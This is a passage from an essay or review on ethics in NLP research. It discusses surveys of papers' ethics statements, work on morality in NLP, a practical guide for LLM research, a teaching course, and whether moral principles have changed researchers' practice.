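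Researchers have since written about ethics more often. Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, extracted ethics statements from 480 of 3,357 papers published in 2022 and from 1,100 of 4,691 published in 2023, a rise from 14 to 23 per cent. Most statements were disclaimers, for example that the work raised no ethical concerns or that the authors had followed the ACL's code. More than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people and found that members of the public raised concerns missing from the statements, including the centralisation of power. Kalluri would probably see this as support for her argument.

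Even among NLP papers on morality, most do not mention an ethical theory. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) reviewed 92 such papers, including attempts to build systems that judge whether an act is wrong. Only 26 mentioned consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics, and 16 discussed them in detail. Far more papers (59) drew on moral psychology, which describes how people make moral judgements but cannot by itself show which are correct. The share of papers that name a theory is presumably lower in NLP as a whole, where most papers are not about morality.

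Practical guides also manage largely without moral theory. For *The Only Way is Ethics*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and turned it into a list of dos and don'ts for working with large language models. They tell researchers to treat paid annotators as human participants and obtain their informed consent. They also recommend asking at the outset why anyone should automate a task, which partly answers critics concerned with power. They don't derive this advice from a moral theory, and they acknowledge that their sources reflect a largely Western moral perspective.

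Teaching can follow the same pattern. Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025), in *Practising responsibility*, describe a university course on ethics in NLP that they have taught in the Netherlands and Italy. Students compare published ethics statements with the Responsible NLP checklist. In another exercise, one student types out what people say in class, and the others discuss who owns the transcript. The transcript exercise is a good way to make students think about consent, but none of the six weekly topics is ethical theory.

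None of these surveys or guides shows that either principle has changed what researchers do. Respect for autonomy has clear counterparts in the new rules, but those rules draw on older research ethics and data protection law. Rogers and colleagues, for instance, based their checklist partly on European data protection rules and the NAACL guidelines. The principle therefore mostly provides a moral reason for practices the field was already adopting. That reason can still matter to a researcher deciding whether to ask for consent when neither the law nor a reviewer requires it.

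Rogers and colleagues' checklist and the advice of Ungless and colleagues both encourage researchers to consider how others might misuse their work, but neither tells them to apply the generalisation principle by checking whether their reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them. Santy and colleagues suggested repeating their survey after a few years, which could show whether ethics review has led more researchers to seek approval. Researchers would also have to name the theory behind their choices, as Vida and colleagues recommend for work on morality, before anyone could tell whether a moral principle had influenced them.
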